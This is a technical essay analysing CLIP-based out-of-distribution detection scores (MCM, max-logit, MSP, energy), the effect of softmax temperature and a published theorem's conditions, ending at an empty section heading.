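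## Why does the softmax help where raw similarity does not?

MCM differs from max-logit only in applying a softmax. Ming and colleagues compared the two using CLIP-B/16 on the four usual OOD sources. The table shows the average FPR95 in per cent.

| ID classes | Max-logit | MCM |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 69.08 | 42.74 |
| ImageNet-20 | 13.93 | 2.60 |
| ImageNet-10 | 2.22 | 0.33 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 2.37 | 1.86 |
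| Stanford Cars (car models) | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 0.14 | 1.70 |

On ImageNet-1k, the softmax cut FPR95 by about 19 points on Places and by more on the other three sources. On Oxford Pets, it made detection slightly worse. On Food-101, max-logit had fewer errors than the softmax on three of the four sources, but its error rate on Textures (8.33% against 4.04%) was high enough to make its average worse.

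The softmax probably helped on the ImageNet lists because they mix animals, vehicles and other objects, while the other lists each cover one subject. The length of the class list doesn't explain the pattern, since the softmax helped with only ten ImageNet classes but not with 196 car models.

### Similarities in a narrow band

Ming and colleagues begin their explanation with the finding that nearly all of CLIP's similarities lie between 0.1 and 0.3. *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024) reports that even the similarity between a CIFAR-10 image and its own class name peaks around 0.25. In such a narrow range, an OOD image's best match can easily be as high as an ID image's.

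ID and OOD images differ more in their other similarities than in their highest one. According to Ming and colleagues, an OOD image matches all the class texts about equally, whereas an ID image's highest similarity is further above its average similarity. They also assume this near-equality for OOD images in a theorem about the softmax.

They attribute the near-equality to contrastive training, which tends to spread vectors evenly over a sphere. In 512 dimensions, evenly spread points are almost equally far from one another. But this can't be the whole reason, because their cosines would centre on 0 and mostly stay within 0.09 of it. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, offer a likely reason for the higher values. They found that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors form two separate shells, neither centred on the origin. Off-centre shells can give every image-text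 pair a similar baseline similarity, whatever their content.

Ming and colleagues contrast CLIP with ordinary classifiers trained by cross-entropy. Cross-entropy training raises the softmax probability of the correct class and lowers the others, which makes the classifier's logits peaked. A softmax at τ = 1 then pushes the top probability close to 1 for ID and OOD images alike. This is why the energy score did better than the softmax in the house-number example from Liu and colleagues.

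The contrast is smaller than it sounds, because CLIP's training loss is also a cross-entropy. One half of the loss applies a softmax over the captions in a batch, and the other half applies one over the images (Levi and Gilboa). These softmaxes use CLIP's own low temperature, which makes their outputs peaked too. The similarities look flat only before CLIP multiplies them by 100.

A softmax can also help an ordinary classifier if the temperature is high enough. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tried temperatures up to 1,000 on classifiers trained by cross-entropy. On one network trained on CIFAR-10, their method cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. The method also changes each image slightly before scoring it, so the temperature may not account for all of the improvement. They analyzed the softmax and found that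 at high temperatures the score depends mainly on how far the largest output exceeds the others.

### What the softmax removes

Ming and colleagues describe the softmax as magnifying the difference between ID and OOD images. But FPR95 and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores, so the softmax must improve them by changing that order. Squaring every max-logit score, for example, would change the spacing of the scores but not their order, so both metrics would stay the same.

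De la Jara and colleagues (2026) identify how the softmax helps. MCM ignores any shift shared by all the similarities, so subtracting an image's average similarity from each of them does not change its score.

Let d_k be the difference between s_k and that average, and let V be the variance of the similarities, which is the average of the squared differences. At τ = 1, the differences are small enough to use

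exp(d_k) ≈ 1 + d_k + d_k²/2

The d_k add up to zero, so summing this over all K classes gives K(1 + V/2). Dividing exp(max d_k) by that sum and taking the logarithm gives

log(MCM) ≈ (max-logit − average similarity) − log K − V/2

The term in brackets is the sharpness, and log K is the same for every image. The variance term differs between images, but it is tiny. If the similarities have a standard deviation of 0.02 for one image and 0.04 for another, the variance term shifts their relative scores by 0.0006, whereas the dog's sharpness in the 1,000-class example was 0.12.

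MCM therefore ranks images almost entirely by sharpness and discards level. In the earlier, simpler approximation, τ only rescales the sharpness term, so raising τ further should barely change the ranking. This fits a test by Ming and colleagues in which τ = 10 performed about as well as τ = 1, even though the higher value flattens the softmax.

In tests on ImageNet-1k by De la Jara and colleagues, MCM had an FPR95 of 60.0% and max-logit 72.7%. The highest similarity minus the average similarity performs within 0.2 points of MCM, so subtracting the average accounts for practically all of MCM's lead.

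### Why subtracting the average can help

An image's average similarity is also its similarity to the average of the class text vectors. With v for the image vector, t_k for the text vector of class k and t̄ for the average of the text vectors,

max-logit − average similarity = max_k v·(t_k − t̄)

The subtraction therefore removes whatever all the class texts have in common. For ImageNet-1k, this shared part includes the words "this is a photo of a" and anything else that makes CLIP's text vectors alike. *When Text and Images Don't Mix* found that these vectors cluster closely even for unrelated names such as "airplane" and "cat". How well an image matches the shared part probably depends little on whether it shows one of the 1,000 classes.

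When the labels are all cat and dog breeds, the part of the similarity they share also reflects how well an image matches the general idea of a pet. A photograph of a spaniel matches that idea and one of a mountain does not, but MCM discards this evidence. This would explain why max-logit did better on Oxford Pets. De la Jara and colleagues report other datasets on which the level of the similarities is more useful than how sharply one label stands out.

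Differences in average similarity between images don't affect ordinary classification. If one photograph's similarities are all 0.05 lower than another's, CLIP still gives both the same label. But a detector applies one threshold to all images, so the first photograph may fall below it while the second does not. CLIP's training only partly discourages such differences, because they cancel in the half of the loss that compares captions for one image and affect only the half that compares images for one caption.

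The same problem arises when a user searches a collection of images with a text query. *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval* (2024) found that some images are "hubs", returned as the match for more than 100 different captions. The proposed correction subtracts from each image's scores a multiple of its average similarity to the reference queries closest to it. This improved retrieval and left fewer hubs. These results are good evidence that some images score high with texts in general, although the correction averages over only the closest texts, while MCM in effect averages over the whole class list.

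The cause of these differences is less clear. Levi and Gilboa measured how similar each image is on average to other images, and found that images of common subjects lie closer to the average image than images of unusual ones. How common a subject is might also affect how well its image matches texts in general, but their measure compares images only with other images.

Clutter is another possible cause. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) found that the more labelled objects a photograph contains, the less similar it is to the label of any one of them. Beyond six to eight objects, the similarity is about the same as for random noise. A crowded ID photograph may therefore get a low max-logit. Subtracting the average would help only if the similarities to absent objects also fell, which the experiment did not measure.

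A small model shows how much such differences could matter. Max-logit is the sum of an image's average similarity and its sharpness. Suppose that:

- sharpness averages 0.12 for ID images and 0.08 for OOD images, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each group
- average similarity has the same mean in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.03
- the two quantities are independent and normally distributed

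In this model, the FPR95 is 36% for sharpness alone and 70% for max-logit. The average similarity only adds noise to max-logit, because it is no higher for ID images than for OOD images. If the standard deviation of the average similarity were 0.01 instead, max-logit would have an FPR95 of 44%.

Now suppose that the average similarity is 0.06 lower for OOD images, again with a standard deviation of 0.03. Sharpness still has an FPR95 of 36%, but max-logit improves to 13%. Whether to subtract the average therefore depends on how much it varies within each group and on how much it differs between them. (All these figures are invented.)

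On ImageNet classes, the average logit seems to differ little between ID and OOD images. Liang and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on logit distributions, observed that the averages are often similar, while the logits of ID images are more peaked. With the larger CLIP-L and ImageNet-1k as ID, they also found that the classes CLIP did not choose had slightly higher logits for OOD images than for ID images. In that case, subtracting the average removes noise and also helps separate the two groups, because a high average is weak evidence that an image is OOD.

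### The advantage shrinks on harder images

The assumption that an OOD image matches all the class texts about equally is more plausible for landscapes and patterns than for animals that aren't among the classes. If MCM works because this assumption holds, its lead over raw similarity should shrink on OOD images that resemble some of the classes.

Liang and colleagues report results that fit this prediction. The table gives their FPR95 values in per cent for CLIP-B/16, with ImageNet-1k as the in-distribution dataset. ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD are two more datasets with categories outside the 1,000 classes.

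| OOD source | Max-logit | MCM |
|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 79.41 | 79.67 |
| ImageNet-O | 77.15 | 75.85 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 75.85 | 80.98 |

Max-logit was slightly better on average, at 77.47% against 78.83% (lower is better). With 100 ImageNet classes as ID, it was also better, at 46.68% against 49.94%. The 26-point gain on ImageNet-1k in 2022 therefore depends on both the class list and the choice of OOD images.

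### Other measures of peakedness

Ming and colleagues tested three other measures of peakedness on ImageNet-1k with CLIP-B/16 and the four usual OOD sources, and all three did much worse than MCM. Such measures might be expected to work too if ID images have more peaked similarities.

| Score | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy of the softmax values | 92.37 | 62.29 |
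| Variance of the similarities | 78.11 | 73.04 |
| Gap between the two highest similarities | 89.19 | 70.22 |
| MCM | 42.74 | 90.77 |

Like MCM, these scores don't change when all the similarities shift by the same amount. This property is therefore not enough to make a score work, and the three failures must have other causes.

The gap between an image's two highest similarities can be a misleading score when several classes look alike. ImageNet's classes include more than 100 breeds of dog, so a photograph of a beagle may match another hound almost as well. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the beagle photograph's two highest similarities are 0.27 and 0.26, an OOD image's are 0.20 and 0.18, and the rest are 0.15 for both images. The gap is 0.01 for the beagle and 0.02 for the OOD image, so it wrongly ranks the OOD image as more in-distribution. Sharpness is about 0.12 for the beagle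 and 0.05 for the OOD image, which ranks them correctly.

Liang and colleagues report a result consistent with this failure. Their score compares the highest similarity with the average of the next few, and its FPR95 rose when that average included too few classes.

Closely related classes on the list may not fully explain how large the failure is, though. MSP also depends mainly on the classes nearest the top, but in tests by De la Jara and colleagues its FPR95 on ImageNet-1k was 66.4%, only about six points worse than MCM's 60.7%. Those tests used different OOD sources, so the comparison is only rough.

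With 1,000 classes, one strong match has almost no effect on the variance of the similarities. If the best match is 0.12 above the average, it contributes 0.12²/1,000, or about 0.000014. If the similarities have a standard deviation of 0.03, the total variance is 0.0009, so the best match supplies less than 2% of it. The rest comes from differences among the other 999 similarities, for instance because a harbour scene resembles boats more than insects. These differences can be just as large for an OOD image.

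If this reasoning is right, variance should work better on a short list of classes, where each match has more weight. With ten classes, the same match would contribute 0.00144 to the variance. Ming and colleagues compared these scores only on ImageNet-1k, so their results don't test this prediction.

**Entropy.** Entropy measures how evenly the softmax spreads probability over the classes. It is highest, at log K, when all the classes have equal probability. For similarities that differ as little as CLIP's, the same kind of expansion as before gives

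entropy ≈ log K − V/(2τ²)

At τ = 1, ranking images by negative entropy is therefore nearly the same as ranking them by variance. This explains why entropy does badly, but the two scores should then have almost the same error rates, and in the 2022 results they differ by 14 points on average. On SUN, the FPR95 is 93.79% for entropy and 68.71% for variance, while on iNaturalist entropy is slightly better, at 84.44% against 87.42%.

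The expansion can't account for differences this large. The entropy calculation may have used a different temperature, or rounding may be responsible. With 1,000 classes and τ = 1, the entropies all lie just below 6.908 and typically differ by less than a thousandth. 16-bit arithmetic, which is common on graphics processors, rounds to steps of about 0.004 in that range and would erase most of the differences between them.

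A later experiment suggests that the discrepancy comes from the calculation. De la Jara and colleagues built a detector that rejects an image if any one of several scores is unusually low for an ID image. Combining MCM with entropy gave the same average FPR95 over their core benchmarks as combining it with variance, 47.2%, as the expansion would predict. MCM alone averaged 42.6%.

The expansion links entropy to variance rather than to the sharpness that MCM measures. Entropy also raised the error from about 42.6%, whereas a redundant score would have left it nearly unchanged. Both results count against their description of entropy as largely redundant with that sharpness.

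## Does the published theorem explain the gain?

Ming and colleagues support their account of the softmax with a theorem that MCM accepts no more OOD images than max-logit does if the temperature is above a certain value. They estimate that value for CLIP and conclude that the softmax at τ = 1 is "provably superior" to the raw similarity on the dataset they checked. The proof is valid, but its condition does not hold on every dataset, and raising the temperature does little to make it hold.

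### The statement

For a given image, let s_max be the highest similarity and s_2nd the second highest. Max-logit accepts the image if s_max is above a threshold λ_wo ("wo" for "without softmax"), and MCM accepts it if the softmax value is above a threshold λ. In practice, each threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images.

The theorem assumes that there is a number δ such that, for every OOD image, the K − 1 similarities below the highest are on average less than δ below s_2nd. This assumption formalizes the observation that an OOD image matches all the class texts about equally. It does not limit how far the highest similarity can exceed the second.

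Some δ always exists, because two cosines can't differ by more than 2. The assumption is therefore informative only when δ is small. Its size matters through the constant

T = λ(K − 1)(λ_wo + δ − s_2nd) / (Kλ − 1)

The theorem's conclusion is that for any τ above T, the false positive rate of MCM at threshold λ is no higher than that of max-logit at threshold λ_wo.

### The proof

1. Rewrite the condition for acceptance. MCM exceeds λ exactly when the sum of exp((s_k − s_max)/τ) over all K classes is less than 1/λ.
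2. Remove the exponentials. Since exp(x) is never less than 1 + x, the sum of 1 + (s_k − s_max)/τ is also less than 1/λ. Rearranging shows that the differences s_max − s_k add up to more than (K − 1/λ)τ.
3. Split each difference at the second-highest similarity, into s_max − s_2nd and s_2nd − s_k. By the assumption, the second parts add up to less than (K − 1)δ. Dividing by K − 1 gives s_max > s_2nd − δ + λ′, where λ′ = (K − 1/λ)τ/(K − 1).
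4. Compare the thresholds. If s_2nd − δ + λ′ is at least λ_wo, then s_max is above λ_wo, so max-logit accepts the image too. Solving for τ gives the constant T.

This proves that when the condition holds, max-logit accepts every OOD image that MCM accepts, which is a stronger result than an inequality between their false positive rates. So if max-logit has the lower false positive rate on some dataset, the condition must fail for at least some of that dataset's OOD images.

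The theorem also allows the two rates to be equal. It can rule out a loss from using the softmax, but it can't predict a gain as large as the 26 points on ImageNet-1k.

### The numerical check

Ming and colleagues checked the condition with 100 ImageNet classes as ID and iNaturalist as OOD, where the softmax lowered FPR95 by 22.6 points. From plots of the scores, they estimated λ_wo as 0.26, δ as 0.03, s_2nd as 0.23 and λ as 0.011. With K = 100, this gives

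T = 0.011 × 99 × 0.06 / (1.1 − 1) ≈ 0.65

Their temperature of 1 is higher than 0.65, so the condition appears to hold. But the denominator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a slight change in λ changes T a lot.

| λ | Kλ − 1 | T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0105 | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| 0.0110 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 0.0115 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

These values of λ span the range that rounds to 0.011. Below λ ≈ 0.0106, T exceeds 1, the temperature in use, so the theorem does not apply.

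The other three estimates have only two decimal places, so their combined value of 0.06 could be off by up to 0.015. Allowing for all the rounding, T could be between about 0.34 and 1.56. The condition may well hold on this dataset, but the published figures are rounded too coarsely to confirm it.

### T rises with the temperature

With λ fixed, a user can always meet the condition "for any τ above T" by raising the temperature, but this is useless in practice because it pushes every MCM score down towards 1/K. At τ = 10 and λ = 0.011, an image would need a best match almost 1 above its average similarity to pass, far more than CLIP's narrow band of similarities allows. The detector would reject every image, including the ID ones, so its false positive rate would be zero.

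A fair comparison resets λ at each temperature so that MCM still accepts 95% of ID images. Let g be the threshold that does this for sharpness, the highest similarity minus the average. By the large-temperature approximation of De la Jara and colleagues, the matching threshold for MCM is

λ ≈ 1/K + g/(Kτ)

Then Kλ − 1 is about g/τ. When K and τ are large, λ(K − 1) is close to 1, so

T ≈ τ(λ_wo + δ − s_2nd)/g

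The condition τ > T therefore becomes

g > λ_wo + δ − s_2nd

The temperature has cancelled out. With λ = 0.011 at τ = 1, g is about 0.10, and the right-hand side is 0.06. The next table gives λ and T for other temperatures, with g held at 0.10.

| τ | λ | T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0120 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.0110 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.0101 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 0.01001 | 59 |

T rises almost in proportion to τ, so a dataset that clearly fails the condition at τ = 1 will also fail it at τ = 100. This fits what Ming and colleagues report, that temperatures from 0.5 to 100 perform similarly. Setting τ = 0.5 seems to break the condition if T stays at 0.65, but the condition holds once λ is reset.

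The reduced condition also explains the sensitivity to rounding. Lowering λ slightly, from 0.011 to 0.0105, halves g from 0.10 to 0.05, which is below the required 0.06.

### The condition is about average similarity

T is constant in the formula, but s_2nd differs from image to image. For the theorem to cover all OOD images, the condition must hold even for the image with the lowest s_2nd, not just for a typical value such as 0.23.

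Suppose an OOD image has similarities of 0.25 and 0.16 to its two closest classes and 0.14 to each of the other 98 (invented figures). It satisfies the assumption with δ = 0.03, because its lower similarities are on average 0.02 below the second highest. MCM accepts the image because its score, 0.01115, is above the threshold of 0.011. Max-logit rejects it because its highest similarity, 0.25, is below the threshold of 0.26. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because putting s_2nd = 0.16 into the formula gives T = 1.42.

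What sets this image apart is its low average similarity, about 0.14. The quantity s_2nd − δ in the theorem is just a lower bound on the average of all the similarities except the highest. At high temperatures, the argument is simpler if it uses the image's overall average directly:

- MCM accepts an image when s_max is above the average plus g.
- If the average is at least λ_wo − g, then s_max must be above λ_wo.
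- Max-logit therefore accepts the image as well.

With the estimates above, λ_wo − g is 0.16, so MCM can't do worse than max-logit if every OOD image has an average similarity of at least 0.16.

The same reasoning also shows that max-logit can't do worse than MCM if every OOD image has an average similarity below λ_wo − g. Any OOD image that max-logit accepts has a highest similarity above λ_wo, so its sharpness is above g and MCM accepts it too.

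The softmax is therefore reliable when OOD images match the class texts fairly well on average, and max-logit is reliable when they match all the class texts poorly. Landscapes probably match the cat and dog breeds of Oxford Pets poorly, which would fit max-logit's lower error rate there.

Most OOD collections probably contain images on both sides of the cut-off. By the same argument, MCM's false positive rate can then exceed max-logit's by at most the share of OOD images whose average similarity is below λ_wo − g. If 3% of the images are below that value, MCM can be at most three percentage points worse. The actual gain from the softmax is the share of OOD images that only max-logit accepts minus the share that only MCM accepts.

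The theorem thus gives a sufficient condition that users have to check separately for each class list and each source of OOD images. The check needs OOD images, because s_2nd and δ describe them, so a user who has none can't tell whether the guarantee applies. Anyone who does have them can measure both false positive rates directly.

### Later theorems

Later papers have mostly cited or extended the result without testing its condition. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) repeats the claim that a softmax with temperature scaling improves the separation of ID and OOD images, and adds that the right temperature depends on the dataset. Whether the softmax beats the raw maximum also depends on the dataset, and once τ is high, tuning it further can't change which score does better.

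Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, extend the argument to a detector that receives a series of class lists over time. For each class position, their score adds the softmax value from the current list to a weighted softmax value from an earlier list, then takes the largest total. Their theorem compares this score with ordinary MCM "at an adjusted threshold". At that threshold, MCM may accept a different share of ID images than their score does, so even a correct proof would not show that the earlier list helps when the shares are equal. They state that they have not verified their assumptions.

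The proof has a gap. One step treats exp(a) + A exp(b) as equal to exp(a + Ab), where a and b are similarities divided by τ and A is the weight on the earlier list. With a = b = 0.2 and A = 1, which are plausible values at τ = 1, the first expression is 2.44 and the second is 1.49. The proof needs an upper bound on the false positive rate, and replacing a score with a smaller one can't provide one.

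Sekeh and Wisell also give a guarantee for the raw maximum, which they call the cosine form of MCM. If the mean scores of ID and OOD images differ by η and the two score variances sum to ν, AUROC is at least η²/(η² + ν). This bound holds for any score distributions, but it is weak. For a mean difference of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.02 in each group, it guarantees an AUROC of only 53%, whereas normally distributed scores would give about 86%.

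In *ΔEnergy*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) restate the original theorem as a formal guarantee for MCM and add one for their own score. In its simplest form, ΔEnergy measures how much an image's energy rises when its highest similarity is set to zero. The energy rises because they keep the minus sign from physics, which the energy score defined earlier omits. They prove that ΔEnergy's false positive rate is no higher than MCM's if both scores use the same temperature τ and threshold λ and the highest similarity is at most τ log 2 (0.69 at τ = 1).

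The proof shows that ΔEnergy is never larger than MCM for the same image, but this holds for ID images as well as OOD ones. The dog in the earlier four-breed example scores 0.265 with MCM and 0.065 with ΔEnergy, so at a shared threshold of 0.26, ΔEnergy rejects the dog along with the wolf. Halving every MCM score would satisfy the same inequality without changing how the images rank. The original theorem avoids this problem by using a separate threshold for each score.

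A second theorem by Zhu and colleagues shows that ΔEnergy gives a larger gap between the scores of an ID image and an OOD image than MCM does. It assumes that the ID image has the higher maximum similarity and that the remaining similarities are about the same for both. Max-logit already ranks any such pair correctly, so the theorem doesn't cover the pairs that max-logit ranks incorrectly.

Their experiments include cases where the raw maximum did better than MCM. On four harder tests built by splitting up the classes of ImageNet-1k, Zhu and colleagues report these FPR95 values in per cent:

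| Test | Max-logit | MCM |
|---|---|---|
| Split 1 | 0.49 | 9.17 |
| Split 2 | 8.69 | 56.40 |
| Split 3 | 34.34 | 33.05 |
| Split 4 | 2.66 | 4.73 |

The size of these gaps is uncertain. On the usual ImageNet test, Zhu and colleagues list an FPR95 of 52.49% for max-logit, compared with 69.08% in the 2022 results, so they may have calculated max-logit differently. If both columns use the same similarities, the theorem's condition must fail for some of the OOD images in splits 1, 2 and 4.

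## What does the temperature change, and why does energy fail at the usual setting?

The temperature determines how many of the class names have a real effect on MCM. If s_max is the highest similarity, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(s_max/τ) gives

MCM = 1 / Σ_k exp(−(s_max − s_k)/τ)

The best-matching class adds exactly 1 to the sum. Every other class adds an amount that depends on τ and on how far its similarity lies below the best one:

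| Distance below the best similarity | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 0.00005 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

At τ = 0.01, only the classes that score closest to the best one matter. A single class 0.01 below the best adds 0.37, while 900 classes 0.10 below it together add only 0.04. At τ = 1, a distant class counts almost as much as a close one. MSP therefore mostly measures the best class's lead over the second-best, while MCM mostly measures its lead over the average.

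### Why the ranking stops changing

When τ is well above the spread of the similarities, the earlier approximation for τ = 1 generalises to

τ log(K × MCM) ≈ sharpness − V/(2τ)

where V is again the variance of the image's similarities. The left side ranks images in the same order as MCM. On the right, τ affects only the variance term, which shrinks as τ grows.

For the earlier pair of images, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04, the variance terms differ by 0.0012 at τ = 0.5, 0.0006 at τ = 1 and 0.000006 at τ = 100. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 100 can therefore reorder only images whose scores were almost tied.

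Ming and colleagues found similar performance at temperatures from 0.5 to 100. The lowest of these is 50 times CLIP's own temperature (τ = 0.01), so their finding doesn't mean that MSP, which uses CLIP's temperature, performs like MCM.

### CLIP's own temperature compared with τ = 1

The two temperatures can rank images differently when several listed classes look alike. Suppose the list holds 200 bird species. A photograph of a listed gull has a similarity of 0.32 to its own species, 0.31 to each of four other gulls and 0.24 to the other 195 species. An OOD image has similarities of 0.20 and 0.17 to its two closest species and 0.14 to the rest. (The figures are invented.)

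| τ | Gull (ID) | OOD image | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.394 | 0.649 | OOD image |
| 0.02 | 0.143 | 0.090 | Gull |
| 0.1 | 0.0108 | 0.0091 | Gull |
| 1 | 0.00541 | 0.00531 | Gull |
| 100 | 0.0050039 | 0.0050030 | Gull |

At τ = 0.01, the correct species loses most of its probability to the four similar gulls, although all five species are on the list. At τ = 1, those gulls are only four of the 200 classes and barely affect the score.

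De la Jara and colleagues compared MSP and MCM in 13 test settings with CLIP-B/16. The table gives FPR95 in per cent for some of these settings.

| ID classes | MSP, τ = 0.01 | MCM, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 79.0 | 26.1 |
| Oxford Pets | 37.8 | 7.5 |
| Food-101 | 20.8 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.0 | 19.3 |
| ImageNet-1k | 66.4 | 60.7 |
| ImageNet-200 | 36.3 | 34.8 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 99.2 | 99.6 |
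| Caltech-101 (varied objects) | 32.6 | 37.5 |
| Average of all 13 settings | 57.2 | 48.2 |

MCM had the lower error rate in nine settings. Birds, pets and dishes account for about four-fifths of its average advantage, which is consistent with the gull example. On the birds, AUROC was 68.1% for MSP and 94.1% for MCM, so the difference isn't limited to one threshold.

Caltech-101 was the only setting where MSP did clearly better. Its classes are mostly unrelated objects, so probably few other labels match an image almost as well as the correct one. The gap between the two highest similarities may therefore be more informative there.

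Ming and Li found a similar pattern against the four older OOD sources. With MCM instead of MSP, FPR95 fell from 28.00% to 3.02% on Oxford Pets, from 14.60% to 0.11% on car models and from 14.07% to 3.03% on Food-101. On Caltech-101 it fell only from 17.88% to 15.28%. Both studies show large differences on lists of similar classes, but the direction of the small Caltech-101 difference depends on the test.

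The temperature also affects whether fine-tuning seems to help. Ming and Li fine-tuned CLIP on 16 labelled images per class from Caltech-101, using CoOp, a method that learns the prompt's wording as vectors. FPR95 fell from 15.28% to 6.41% with MCM but rose from 17.88% to 26.66% with MSP, so someone who looked only at MSP would conclude that fine-tuning had made detection worse.

### Does each dataset need its own temperature?

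Ming and Li say that τ needs tuning on each dataset, but their zero-shot MCM results on pets, cars and dishes are slightly worse than those Ming and colleagues obtained with τ = 1 throughout. The published figures therefore show no benefit from tuning. According to the approximation, changing a temperature that is already above about 0.5 should help little.

*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* also treats τ as dependent on the dataset. But its three class lists have only two names each: a normal eye and diabetic retinopathy, benign tissue and adenocarcinoma, and a normal chest scan and pneumonia. With one text per class, MCM for two classes is

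MCM = 1 / [1 + exp(−(s_1 − s_2)/τ)]

where s_1 is the higher similarity. At any temperature, this score rises as the gap between the two similarities rises. Changing τ therefore can't change the ranking, the AUROC or the FPR95, apart from rounding. In the medical tests, MCM's AUROC ranged from 39.8% to 76.4% across three models and three kinds of image to reject, and no choice of τ could have improved any of those figures.

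The Caltech-101 result from De la Jara and colleagues suggests that the better temperature can vary on longer lists. Finding it requires comparing error rates on OOD images, which a zero-shot user may not have. A low temperature is the riskier guess, since it raised FPR95 by 53 points on the birds and lowered it by five on Caltech-101.

### Very high temperatures and rounding

Raising τ barely changes the ranking in exact arithmetic, but it brings the scores closer together. With K = 1,000 and τ = 100, an image with a sharpness of 0.1 scores about 0.001001, one millionth above the minimum of 0.001.

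Half-precision (16-bit) numbers near 0.001 are about one millionth apart. If sharpness ranges from 0 to 0.2, MCM scores stored in this format take only two or three different values across all the images. Most images would then be tied, and there might be no threshold that accepts close to 95% of ID images.

At τ = 1, the same format resolves differences in sharpness of about 0.001, or roughly 200 values over that range. Another common 16-bit format, bfloat16, has steps eight times as wide. Users can avoid the problem by computing the softmax in 32-bit arithmetic or by scoring images by their highest similarity minus the average, which ranks them almost identically.

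### Energy at τ = 1 follows the average similarity

A high temperature suits MCM but removes most of the useful information from the energy score. On ImageNet-1k, De la Jara and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 97.1% for energy at τ = 1, slightly worse than the 95% expected from random guessing. Max-logit had an FPR95 of 75.7% and MCM 60.7%.

To see why, write each similarity as the image's average m plus a difference d_k. The factor exp(m/τ) comes out of the sum, and the same expansion as before gives

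energy ≈ τ log K + m + V/(2τ)

At τ = 1, this is log K plus the average similarity plus half the variance. De la Jara and colleagues derive the same expression. In the earlier four-breed example, it gives 1.3863 + 0.21 + 0.0006 = 1.597 for the dog and 1.3863 + 0.27 + 0.00003 = 1.656 for the wolf. These match the exact values, and nearly all of the difference between the dog and the wolf comes from their average similarities.

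The term log K is the same for every image, and half the variance is usually less than 0.001. Energy at τ = 1 therefore ranks images almost entirely by their average similarity to the listed classes. The best match matters only as one of the K values in that average.

When one class's similarity rises by a small amount, the energy score rises by that amount times the class's softmax probability. With 1,000 classes at τ = 1, every probability is close to 0.001. Raising an image's best similarity by 0.1 therefore adds only about 0.0001 to its energy, while raising all its similarities by 0.001 adds ten times as much.

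At τ = 1, MCM keeps the sharpness and energy keeps the average, which differs little between ID and OOD images on ImageNet-1k.

Energy had an AUROC of 41.2% there, so OOD images tend to score slightly higher than ID images, when they should score lower. If the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the OOD average is about 0.3 standard deviations above the ID average. The FPR95 would then be 97.5%, close to the measured 97.1%. So a small difference in the averages is enough to explain a result worse than guessing.

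Energy at τ = 1 follows the average similarity. De la Jara and colleagues describe energy as preserving the absolute level of the similarities, but they define level as the highest similarity. The choice of measure affected the results of their detector, which rejects an image if any one of several scores is unusually low. Using the average similarity as the measure of level gave an FPR95 of 35.6%. Adding the highest similarity to MCM gave 32.0%, or 30.5% when the detector also checked sharpness. MCM alone had an FPR95 of 42.6%.

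The average is more useful when OOD images match the whole list poorly, and on some datasets energy at τ = 1 does well.

### Energy at a low temperature resembles max-logit

Lowering τ concentrates the softmax on the best matches, so energy moves from the average similarity towards the highest one. With 1,000 classes and τ = 0.01, energy is within 0.069 of max-logit, by the earlier bound of τ log K.

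Even 0.069 is large compared with the narrow band that CLIP's similarities occupy, but energy reaches the limit only if all 1,000 similarities are equal. By the identity that links the three scores,

energy = max-logit − τ log(MCM)

when all the terms use the same temperature. At τ = 0.01, the MCM value in this formula is MSP. An image with an MSP of 0.9 has an energy only 0.001 above its max-logit. For an MSP of 0.5 the difference is 0.007, and for 0.1 it is 0.023.

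Energy gives an image a slightly higher score when other classes have logits close to the top one. This raises the error rate if OOD images have more of these close classes than ID images do.

Liang and colleagues tested zero-shot energy with CLIP-B/16. The first two rows of the table are averages over NINCO, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD, and all figures are FPR95 percentages.

| ID classes | Energy | Max-logit | MCM |
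|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 81.61 | 77.47 | 78.83 |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 52.46 | 46.68 | 49.94 |
| ImageNet-10, with ImageNet-20 as OOD | 8.70 | 8.40 | 6.40 |
| ImageNet-20, with ImageNet-10 as OOD | 20.80 | 20.20 | 22.60 |

Energy was slightly worse than max-logit in every row, by at most six points. The formula predicts this at a low temperature if OOD images tend to have more uncertain top classes. Energy's AUROC on ImageNet-1k was 74.8%, far above the 41.2% that De la Jara and colleagues measured at τ = 1. The OOD images differ, but given so large a gap, Liang and colleagues probably applied the energy formula to CLIP's logits, which already contain the factor of 100.

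The zero-shot energy results from Ming and Li also suggest a low temperature. They report an FPR95 of 58.61% and an AUROC of 88.44% on Caltech-101, while de la Jara and colleagues, using τ = 1 and different OOD images, got 95.1% and 49.1%. In Ming and Li's test, energy still had a much higher FPR95 than max-logit (37.96%) and MCM (15.28%).

These results suggest that CLIP's own scale prevents the near-total failure seen on ImageNet-1k, but they aren't a reason to prefer energy to max-logit, because energy had the higher FPR95 in both studies.

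The medical tests are less informative about the temperature because their lists have only two classes. The best match then makes up half of the average, so energy can resemble max-logit even at τ = 1. The two scores differed in AUROC by less than six points in eight of the nine medical comparisons and by 11 points in the ninth.

### Why energy works better on a trained layer

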